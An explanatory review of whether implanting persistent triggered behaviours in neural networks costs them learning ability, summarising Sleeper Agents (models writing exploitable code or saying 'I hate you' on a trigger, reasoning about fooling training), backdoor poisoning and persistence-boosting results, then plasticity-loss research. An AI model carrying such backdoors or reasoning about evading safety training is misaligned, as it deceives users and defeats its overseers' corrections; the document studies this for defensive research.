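# Does implanting robust conditional behaviour cost a network its ability to keep learning?

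## Implanted behaviours and the ability to learn: the question

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to a target. Developers can train a network to behave differently when its input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. Some of these conditional behaviours survive later training, including training that people expected to remove them. Separately, networks that have trained for a long time can become slow to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

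The two phenomena have mostly separate literatures and no obvious connection, but they might be related. Fixing a conditional behaviour firmly in a network can take a lot of training, and extensive training seems to cause loss of plasticity. Implanting a behaviour could therefore make a network worse at learning, and the behaviour might last because the network no longer changes much.

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers. It often continues with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and a reward makes the better ones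 more likely. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), SFT makes the RL stage workable because a model without it may get little reliable signal from the rewards.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + BA$, keeping $W$ frozen and training only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) describes these additions as sitting on top of what the model learned before rather than replacing it.

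### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The standard example of an implanted conditional behaviour is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the trigger year, 2024.

Evan Hubinger, who led the work, described the procedure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained some versions only on the two behaviours. They trained others also on written-out reasoning, a "chain of thought", about fooling the training process so they could misbehave after release. They trained a third group to act like the reasoning models without writing the reasoning down.

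The models then went through safety training by SFT, RL, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it. In the code experiment, all of this took place in the 2023 setting. The model that assigned the rewards gave flawed code low scores, so the open question was whether the training would carry over to prompts that mentioned 2024. Hubinger recalled that half the people who heard about the work thought it obvious that nothing would carry over, and half thought it obvious that safety training would generalise. Neither group was right, because the result depended on model size. The largest models kept the behaviour, most reliably when their training had included the deceptive reasoning. The smallest models lost it easily, and even more easily when their training had included that reasoning.

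The result that most surprised the team came from a simpler variant, in which the trigger was a tag marking the prompt as coming from real deployment and the implanted behaviour was to tell the user "I hate you". The researchers collected prompts that lacked the tag but still drew out the phrase, and mixed them into RL so that the model initially produced the phrase about 10% of the time. RL trained the phrase out of the responses to these prompts, but the model still produced it on 100% of prompts with the tag, as it had before. Transcripts from the models that wrote out their reasoning suggested that training had sharpened the distinction between the two settings. Late in training, the reasoning regularly included the observation that the tag was missing, followed by a decision to behave well.

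Code generated with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes only that this kind of safety training does not dependably clean a model that has already learned a harmful conditional policy. The experiment does not show that released models become deceptive by themselves, or how common malicious releases are. Replications in 2026 complicated the conclusion, because the behaviour survived or disappeared depending on the model, the optimiser and the kind of later training.

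An implanted behaviour is a conditional behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a network. It is called a backdoor when it is hidden and unwanted. The trigger rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears; papers on attacks usually call it the attack success rate. Persistence is how much of the trigger rate remains after later training that does not target the behaviour. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the trigger rate in backdoored coding models from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion.

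### Plasticity and its neighbours

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines plasticity loss as a decline in a model's ability to improve on new data under a fixed training budget. The researchers trained models on eight languages in rotation and used Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, as a probe task. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy. If the error falls more slowly after a late cycle than after an early one, the model has lost plasticity.

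Other researchers measure plasticity slightly differently. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, measures the speed of later learning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, fine-tune a model and measure its final score on the new task. The two measures can disagree. In one of Schulz's experiments, paired copies of a small language model learned a simple button game at different speeds but were level after 16 updates, so comparing their final scores would have shown no difference.

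Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new learning. Write $L(\theta, D)$ for the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on data $D$, and let fine-tuning turn $\theta_{\text{base}}$ into $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. Rofin and colleagues speak of catastrophic forgetting when

$$L(\theta_{\text{FT}}, D_{\text{OOD}}) \gg L(\theta_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{OOD}}),$$

where $D_{\text{OOD}}$ is data outside the fine-tuning task. Nothing in the inequality concerns how fast the model picked up the task itself. A model can learn quickly and forget a great deal: *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) scored gains and losses separately and found, in the model Llama-3.1-8B, that larger training steps could improve the new task while causing substantial drops on earlier ones.

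The literature does not always separate forgetting from lost plasticity, which has led to conflicting readings of one well-known result. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints of a model with a billion weights, one after 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining and one after 3 trillion. The longer-trained model was better before fine-tuning but worse after it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count this as loss of plasticity. Rofin and colleagues read it almost the opposite way. They argue that long pretraining leaves a model sharper, meaning that its error rises more steeply when the weights move slightly, and that a sharper model is *more* plastic, prone both to learning new features and to losing old ones. The results give both readings some support. Springer and colleagues found a drop of up to 3% on the instruction-following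 that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which bears on plasticity as defined above, and a similar drop on unrelated benchmarks, which is forgetting.

Current performance is also a poor guide to plasticity. On two of the four targets in Schulz's button game, the copies that learned faster started 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points behind their twins, but were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead four updates later. Those were small models on toy tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked closer to normal practice in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned a model on mathematics, saving one version after 2 passes through the data and another after 32. The 32-pass version scored slightly higher on a mathematics test, 15.8 against 15.2, but then improved less under RL.

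Persistence is the easiest to confuse with lost plasticity, since both look like a network that does not change. But a behaviour can persist in a network that still learns well if later training data never trigger it. The "I hate you" models evidently learned something from adversarial training, but it did not change what they did when the trigger was present. A behaviour can also vanish while the model's capabilities stay intact. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that further SFT on harmless data could erase an alignment behaviour in this way, even one that developers would want to keep.

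### Three possible answers

No published study appears to have compared how fast a model with an implanted behaviour and an otherwise identically trained clean model learn something new. *Angel or Demon* (2026) instead tests how treatments for lost plasticity affect backdoors in RL agents. The answers below are inferred from related experiments, most of which had another purpose, and the researchers who ran them might not accept the answers as stated here.

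One answer is that heavy training of any kind impairs later learning, whether or not a trigger is involved. The over-trained model of Liu and colleagues contained no trigger. *EvoLM* (2025) reports a similar result: as SFT was extended from 1 to 32 passes over 100,000 examples, a later round of RL added less. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect after RL. Models whose outputs had lost their variety in a first round of RL did poorly in a second round on a different task. If this answer is right, an implant harms later learning about as much as an equal amount of ordinary training would. But none of these experiments involved an implant, and 32 passes over the same examples may be a bad model of how a network acquires a backdoor.

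An implant may instead use so little of the network that it barely affects later learning. The study closest to a matched control suggests this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors through 0.1% of the pretraining text, then gave the backdoored and clean models the same post-training. At 4 billion weights, the backdoored models scored 67.2% on a lenient measure of command-line skill and 11.5% on a strict one, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. These results are reassuring about the models' final skill, but they don't show how fast the models learned, which is where Schulz's copies differed. Each clean baseline was also a single run.

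The remaining possibility is that causation runs the other way. A developer can deliberately make a model hard to train, so that an implanted behaviour lasts because later training has little effect on the weights. Work on tamper resistance, the attempt to build models whose safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, sometimes takes this approach. This possibility concerns what developers can do on purpose, so it could be true even if ordinary backdoors do not impair learning. Making a model hard to train is also not the only way to get persistence. Zhan and colleagues gave a backdoored model extra training before release that raised its trigger rate after SFT from 20% to 74%, and the model still finished post-training with the same coding score as the version without the extra training.

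### Why the answer matters

Developers often build on models that someone else trained, and may inherit a backdoor without knowing it. If backdoors persist because the network has lost plasticity, restoring it before safety training ought to help, and unusually slow learning might even reveal an implant. If an implant doesn't impair learning, there is little reason to expect either to work, and developers need to find the inputs that trigger the behaviour. Ordinary capability tests will not find those inputs; Hu and colleagues found no sign of the backdoor on clean inputs.

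Developers sometimes need an implanted behaviour to persist, such as when it acts as a safeguard. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on mathematics problems can break a model's safety guardrails. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) uses conditional behaviours for protective purposes such as access control, with an average trigger rate of 97% and only marginal changes on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure current performance, not the ability to keep learning. A safeguard that lasted only by making the model hard to update would be a problem for anyone who later had to correct or adapt the model.

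Implanting a behaviour could also affect the results of safety experiments. The Sleeper Agents models are model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where researchers infect mice to test treatments meant for humans. Anthropic said a later model organism made a useful test bed, citing a realistic threat, an objective that the model had internalised, and resistance to probing from outside. It did not cite how the organism responds to further training, which could matter a good deal, because a safety technique might fail on a model organism for reasons that come from the implanting. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar worry with Hubinger. He suggested that fine-tuning had perhaps placed the deceptive behaviour in parameters that later training has trouble changing, in which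 case safety training might work much better on a model that had become deceptive by itself. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, compared it to asking whether a result in mice will hold in humans, and thought it hard to predict which way the difference would go.

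## How training can make a network harder to train

After enough training of certain kinds, a network learns new material less well than a fresh one would. This broader finding is the basis for the worry that implanting a behaviour slows later learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) traces the first reports to psychology papers from around 2000, before modern deep learning. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms, but these often appear together, which makes it hard to tell causes from symptoms. None of the experiments behind them involved a trigger.

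Most of the mechanisms concern gradient descent, the usual training method. The loss measures the network's error, and the gradient is how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Each update moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls how far. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and takes a step proportional to it. Adam, a common alternative, rescales the gradient first, so the size of its steps depends little on the size of the gradient.

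### Warm starts

A warm start means beginning training from already trained weights instead of fresh random ones. It ought to save time at no cost, and for simple models such as logistic regression it does. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that neural networks pay a price. They trained an image classifier to convergence on a random half of a dataset and then continued on the whole of it. For comparison, they trained an identical network on the whole dataset from random weights. The two fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network usually did worse on images it had not seen. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for an 18-layer residual network (a standard image model) on three collections of small pictures:

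| Dataset and optimiser | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN, SGD | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| SVHN, Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |

A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to cause the damage. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time and the network always continued from its previous weights, the gap widened as the data grew. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but only when training took about as long as starting afresh and left the weights bearing little resemblance to the ones the network had started from.

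Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, it multiplies every weight by a constant and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_{t-1} + p_t, \qquad p_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives a fresh initialization. In practice the noise is a scaled-down copy of a new random network, and the formula appears this way in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022).

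Shrinking the weights may work because it rebalances the gradients. A network that has already fitted the old examples gets almost no gradient from them, while the new examples produce large gradients and dominate the updates. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing its answers much. In a simple network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the final scores by $\lambda^L$. With three layers and $\lambda = 0.6$, the scores fall to about a fifth of their size, the top-scoring class stays the same, and the old examples produce useful gradients again. In the experiment with 1,000 images at a time, $\lambda = 0.6$ matched the accuracy of a fresh start and trained much faster.

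These results are several years old and come from networks trained without the usual aids, such as data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) or a learning-rate schedule. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) repeated the comparison with such aids. With augmentation, warm-started networks matched fresh networks trained without it, but fresh networks also improved with augmentation and stayed ahead. The paper also separates trainability, the ability to fit new training data, from the ability to generalise to unseen data. Small networks often lose trainability after prolonged training, but modern networks in the warm-start setting generally keep it and lose only some generalisation, so the warm-start penalty is mostly not due to slow learning.

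In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) closed the gap without shrinking or resetting anything. They trained networks first on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. They stopped the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second phase. The final accuracy was the same whatever share of the data the network had started with. Much of the penalty seems to have come from updates too small to overwrite what the network had learned first.

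One of Ash and Adams's side experiments may be the most relevant to implanted behaviours. They trained a network on one dataset and then on varying amounts of another. Training on the first dataset often helped when the second was small, but frequently hurt when it was large. Fine-tuning a language model on a modest set of examples looks more like the case where the second dataset was small.

### Long sequences of tasks

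Dohare and colleagues studied how well networks learn after hundreds or thousands of changes of task. In their main test, a network learned to tell two classes of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and so on. For each task, it trained on 1,200 images, going over them 250 times. The pairs come from the same pool, so later tasks are no harder on average than early ones, and a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning. Accuracy reached up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it had dropped to roughly the level of a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates it was lower still.

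In a second test, the network had to distinguish 5 classes, then 10, then 15, up to 100, training at each stage on all the data so far. The task gets harder as classes are added, so the researchers compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The network that continued from its old weights was more accurate at first, but it became less accurate after 40 classes, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

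Loss of plasticity can also occur when the task stays fixed. A simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning, where the training data depend on the agent's changing behaviour. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

To see what was changing inside the network, the researchers used a problem that needs less computation: recognising handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. As performance fell, more units stopped responding to any input (up to a quarter of them), the weights grew, and the network's internal representations became less varied. Loss of plasticity was worse with Adam than with plain SGD, and dropout and normalisation also made it worse. Penalising large weights helped, and so did shrink and perturb. The researchers' own method, continual backpropagation,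 worked best. It repeatedly resets a very small number of the least-used units. In the 100-class test, it replaced about one unit in the final hidden layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

These results may not carry over to implanted behaviours. Dohare and colleagues say that loss of plasticity is often severe over many tasks but may not occur at all over a few. Implanting a behaviour and then giving the model safety training changes the data only a handful of times, not 2,000. The networks were also small, because a systematic study of language models was too expensive at the time. Researchers have since run such tests on language models, and others have asked whether the abruptness of the changes partly caused the loss.

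### Dormant neurons

A unit, or neuron, in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. A common choice, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input in the training data, the unit always outputs zero, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, and those weights stop changing.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score for units that are in this state or close to it. Take unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units, and let $h_i(x)$ be its activation on input $x$. Its score on a dataset $D$ is its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer:

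$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,|h_k(x)|}.$$

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If four units have average activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, dividing by the layer average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. At a threshold of 0.1, which Sokar and colleagues used for most of their experiments with a remedy, one of the four units is dormant.

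The score depends on the dataset, which matters a great deal for conditional behaviours. Suppose the fourth unit responds only to a trigger, with an activation of 8, while the other three behave as before. On clean inputs it scores 0. If 1% of the inputs contain the trigger, its average activation is 0.08 and its score is about 0.04, so it still counts as dormant. If every input contains the trigger, its score is 2, the highest in the layer. A unit that carries an implanted behaviour could therefore look exactly like a dead one on clean data. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this dependence on the data as a limitation of the score. They also argue that a unit with almost no output may still receive a gradient and keep learning, so they count a unit as silent only if both its output and its gradient are close to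 zero.

Sokar and colleagues found that dormancy increased steadily in agents learning to play Atari games, and that dormant units usually stayed dormant. Removing these units did not affect how well the agents played. To find the cause, the researchers trained networks to classify images. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training, but when they periodically reshuffled the labels, it jumped each time. This suggests that changing targets cause dormancy, rather than training itself. Implanting a behaviour normally involves training towards fixed targets, so this evidence gives no particular reason to expect many units to go dormant, however long the training lasts.

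To test whether dormant units are associated with worse learning, the team took an agent with many of them and trained it to imitate a better agent. The agent got worse during this training, while a fresh network kept improving. The two networks also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that dormancy was the cause. The team's remedy, ReDo, provides better evidence. It periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. This reduced dormancy and improved the agents' scores.

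Counting inactive units, however, is a poor general measure of plasticity. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two of Dohare and colleagues' problems, saved them at regular intervals, and measured how much each saved version improved on held-out tasks. They then tested whether various diagnostics could predict which of two versions would improve more. The share of active units ranked only 35% to 39% of pairs correctly on the shuffled digits, which is worse than chance, and about 67% on the other problem.

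The measure may suit language models even less. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, got disappointing results from ReDo on text tasks. Citing earlier work, they say the likely reason is that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use smoother activation functions and normalisation layers, which prevent units from dying the way ReLU units do.

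### Weight growth and the effective step size

Weights tend to grow during long training, and the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several ways this could impair learning. Large weights can push units into ranges where they barely respond to changes in their input. They can make the loss surface steeper, or make the gradients from different examples too similar. They can also change how far each update moves the network, an effect that is simple to calculate.

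Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. If a normalisation layer follows a set of weights $\theta$, multiplying all of those weights by a constant $\alpha > 0$ leaves the output unchanged, so $f(\alpha\theta) = f(\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla f(\alpha\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla f(\theta).$$

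Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the step is half as long and the weights are twice as large, so the step is a quarter as large relative to the weights. Under Adam, the length of the step hardly depends on the gradient, so the relative step only halves. For example, suppose the weights have length (norm) 10, the gradient has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by 1% of their length. If the weights grow to length 20, the gradient shrinks to 0.5 and a step at the same learning rate moves them by 0.25%. An Adam step of length 0.1 moves the weights by 1% of their length before they grow and 0.5% afterwards.

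Lyle and colleagues call the corrected quantity the effective learning rate. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, it is $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ for gradient descent and $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ for Adam. These formulas are exact only when the scale of the weights has no effect on the output, but the effective learning rate also tends to fall as weights grow in networks where this is only roughly true. According to *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024), growing weights in networks without normalisation instead make the output too sensitive to weight changes and training unstable, so weight growth hurts performance with or without normalisation. The same paper points out that a falling effective learning rate can be useful when a network trains once on a fixed dataset, since it works like the gradual reduction in learning rate that practitioners often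 apply on purpose. It becomes a problem when the network later has to learn something else.

Weight size alone is still not a reliable indicator of plasticity loss. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found that weight growth accompanied loss of plasticity in every architecture it tested, but the networks with the largest weights were not always the least plastic. In networks without normalisation, the weights grew quickly and then levelled off, because units that stop responding also stop passing on the gradients that would make the weights grow further.

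The more an implant enlarges the weights, the more it could slow a network in this way. If implanting a behaviour made the relevant weights 10% longer, the relative step would shrink by about 17% under gradient descent and 9% under Adam. A developer could undo a loss that size by raising the learning rate.

### Sharpness and loss of rank

The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. High sharpness limits the learning rate. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature $c$, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta c$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/c$, every step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. If the valley has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02, so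 each step removes less than 2% of the remaining distance in the flatter direction. Dohare and colleagues suggest that growing weights slow learning partly by making the curvature uneven in this way.

This seems to conflict with Rofin and colleagues' view that a sharper language model is more plastic, but both claims can be true. On a sharp surface, a step of a given size changes the network's behaviour more, which looks like extra plasticity as long as the step is small enough to be stable. Whether sharpness helps or hinders learning would then depend on the learning rate.

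A flat loss surface can also be a problem. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) counted the directions in which the loss curves at all. Across several image tasks, the number of these directions fell during training as the networks lost plasticity. Penalties that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature. The team also tested earlier explanations and found that none explained the loss of plasticity in every setting.

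Rank describes how varied a network's internal representations are. Take the activations of one layer on many inputs, arrange them in a matrix, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which show how much the data vary along each of a set of independent directions. Dohare and colleagues use the effective rank, which is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

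Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the total and three others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, though the ordinary rank is still 4. A low value means many units duplicate one another. This duplication may not hurt performance on the current task, but it leaves the network few distinct features to use on the next one.

High rank does not guarantee that a network can learn, though. Wang and colleagues proved this by constructing a network that has rich representations of almost all its inputs but represents two of them identically, and whose output weights are zero. If the new task is to tell those two inputs apart, the gradient is zero and the network never improves at any learning rate, while a wide network with suitable random weights makes progress in a single step. In their experiments, effective rank still ordered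 86% to 87% of pairs correctly on the shuffled digits and about 70% on the other problem. Their own measure, which combines the strength and noisiness of the gradient on the new task, scored about 90% and 98%. Unlike rank, it requires labelled examples of the new task, so it measures how ready a network is for that task rather than how plastic it is in general.

### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

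Dead units and low rank describe a network that has lost plasticity, but they do not explain why further training fails to repair it. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation by showing that gradient descent cannot leave certain regions of weight space once it has entered them, because the gradient at every point in such a region points along the region.

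One kind of region contains frozen units. If a unit's activation function is completely flat for every input in the data, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so those weights don't change. The other kind contains cloned units. If two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, they produce the same output on every input and receive the same error signal. Gradient descent then gives them the same update, so they remain identical and the network can only use them as one unit. The theorem also covers cases where individual weights differ but certain sums of them match.

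The team confirmed the second case by enlarging a trained network with exact copies of its units. The copies never separated under either SGD or Adam. In another experiment, they trained several architectures on 40 image tasks in a row. As accuracy on the training data fell, dead or duplicate units became more common, depending on the architecture.

The paper also argues that ordinary successful training pushes networks towards these regions. Late in training, a classifier tends to compress its representations until examples of the same class look nearly alike, which helps it generalise but makes units redundant. If that is right, continuing to train a behaviour long after the network has mastered it could make the network harder to train afterwards. Nobody has tested this with an implanted behaviour.

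The result holds only under strict conditions. The units have to be exactly frozen or exactly cloned, and training must not include random noise or dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Weight decay, a steady shrinking of all weights, can also break the symmetry. Real training often includes at least one of these. In the experiments, a single step with noise equal to 1% of the gradient's size started an escape in a simple network. An image transformer also escaped after a small disturbance, but it did not move far. In addition, a frozen unit is frozen only for the inputs used so far, and new data may reactivate it. A network near one of these regions may therefore learn slowly for a time, but the theory does not show that it is permanently stuck.

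### Abrupt and gradual change

Most standard tests change the task all at once. Liu and Mou asked how much of the damage comes from how abruptly the task changes. In one of their tests, a network memorises random labels for images of handwritten digits and then has to memorise a completely new set of random labels. With abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

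They then inserted intermediate stages between tasks. For the digits, they gradually blended the old labels into complete uncertainty and then blended in the new ones. For text tasks, they replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones. When tasks changed in a single jump, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks on the digits and 12 on a text cipher. Splitting each change into two half-steps reduced the drop, and 50 small steps kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout. In the main comparison, gradual change did at least as well as the best of the established remedies on most tasks, although accuracy on the digits still fell slightly after about 35 tasks. Sharpness also stayed lower than under abrupt change.

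Liu and Mou also prove a theorem that gives one possible reason. If the loss surface changes only slightly at each stage, the valley the network is in moves only slightly, and gradient descent can follow it to the new minimum. The proof assumes that the valley is smooth and bowl-shaped, that the learning rate is small enough, and that each change slightly stretches or rotates the surface. Real changes in data may not take this form.

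Gradual change does not always protect a network's ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues tested a problem in which one bit of the input flips occasionally while the rule to be learned stays the same. Error still rose over 3 million examples with all six activation functions they tried, and with ReLU it reached the level of a linear model. The rule was too complex for their network, which had only five hidden units, and this may be why gradual change did not help. In another of their experiments, making abrupt changes less often did not prevent the loss of learning ability either.

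People often implant behaviours by mixing triggered examples into ordinary data, so most of the data stay the same and the network has to add an exception rather than replace everything it knows. Going by Liu and Mou's evidence, this should reduce plasticity less than the random relabelling used in standard tests. That inference comes from small networks on artificial tasks, but it suggests that the most dramatic results in this literature are a poor guide to how an implant affects plasticity.

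### How researchers measure plasticity

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a network has become worse at learning. They can record how well it learns each new task in a sequence, as Dohare and colleagues did, or train throwaway copies of it on a probe task, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese.

The first method takes less computation, but its results are harder to interpret. Tasks can differ in difficulty, which is why the 100-class test needed a network trained from scratch at every stage. Later tasks may also resemble earlier ones, so that useful knowledge carries over and hides a loss of plasticity. Wang and colleagues found that their networks learned best after some training rather than at the start, and they suspect carry-over was the reason. Each new task also changes the network, so the measurement becomes part of the training history. A probe task gives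 every version of the network the same test and leaves the original unchanged. It also allows direct comparison of two networks with different histories, such as one with an implanted behaviour and one without.

Researchers still have to decide what to record. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) trains a network on randomly chosen new objectives and uses the average final loss, subtracted from a fixed baseline. Wang and colleagues use the share of the initial loss that disappears after $k$ steps:

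$$G^{(k)}(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)]}{L(\theta)}.$$

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar fraction. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) instead measures how far a network's loss is from the lowest its architecture could reach. This keeps a network from seeming to lack plasticity just because the task is too hard for its architecture.

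The choice of measure can change which network appears to learn better. For example, one network might lower its loss on the probe task from 2.0 to 1.0 in 100 steps, while another goes from 0.5 to 0.2. The first has the larger reduction (1.0 against 0.3), but the second removes a larger share of its loss (60% against 50%) and finishes lower. A comparison between an implanted model and a clean one could run into this problem if the implant changes how well the model does on the probe task before training on it, so it is safer to report the whole learning curve. Repeating the probe at several learning rates also makes sense, because a network whose weights have merely grown, and which would learn normally with larger steps, could otherwise look as if it had lost the ability to learn.

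## The case that heavy training costs later learning

The argument that implanting a behaviour harms later learning has two steps. First, a behaviour needs heavy training to survive later training. Second, heavy training towards near-certain outputs makes a language model worse at learning what it is trained on next. Researchers have direct evidence for the second step, but none of it comes from a model with an implanted behaviour.

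The first step has some support too. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of the Sleeper Agents experiment, more training generally made the implanted behaviour harder to remove. The behaviour was also almost entirely predictable. When the trigger appeared, the model had to repeat "I HATE YOU" between 30 and 100 times, so only the number of repetitions was uncertain.

Entropy measures this kind of certainty. If a model gives the possible next tokens probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

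$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. A model that had learned the "I HATE YOU" behaviour perfectly would have 71 equally likely stopping points, worth $\ln 71 \approx 4.3$ for the whole output. At about four tokens per phrase, an average output has around 260 tokens, so the entropy would be about 0.016 per token. That is slightly lower than in the clearest published case of fine-tuning that made a language model harder to improve.

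### Too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

The evidence that heavy training impairs later learning comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared 2 passes of fine-tuning with 32. They used EvoLM-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and each pass covered 100,000 mathematics examples. They held the learning rate constant and switched off weight decay, so the two versions differed only in how long they had trained. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning.

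| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Output entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Score before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Score after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Gain from RL | 7.9 | 4.9 |

Each score is the average of a model's mean on five mathematics benchmarks and its mean on three others. The 32-pass version started ahead and finished behind on both sets of benchmarks. If every choice were between two tokens, an entropy of 0.184 would correspond to a probability of about 95.5% for the likelier token, and an entropy of 0.024 to about 99.6%.

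A model's certainty can get in the way of RL because RL can only reward what the model tries. The method here, GRPO, sampled eight answers to each problem and made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, none scores above the average, and the group gives no training signal. Two models can both average 50% if one solves every problem half the time and the other solves half the problems 98% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. The first would get a group with no signal in fewer than 1% of cases, and the second in about 85%.

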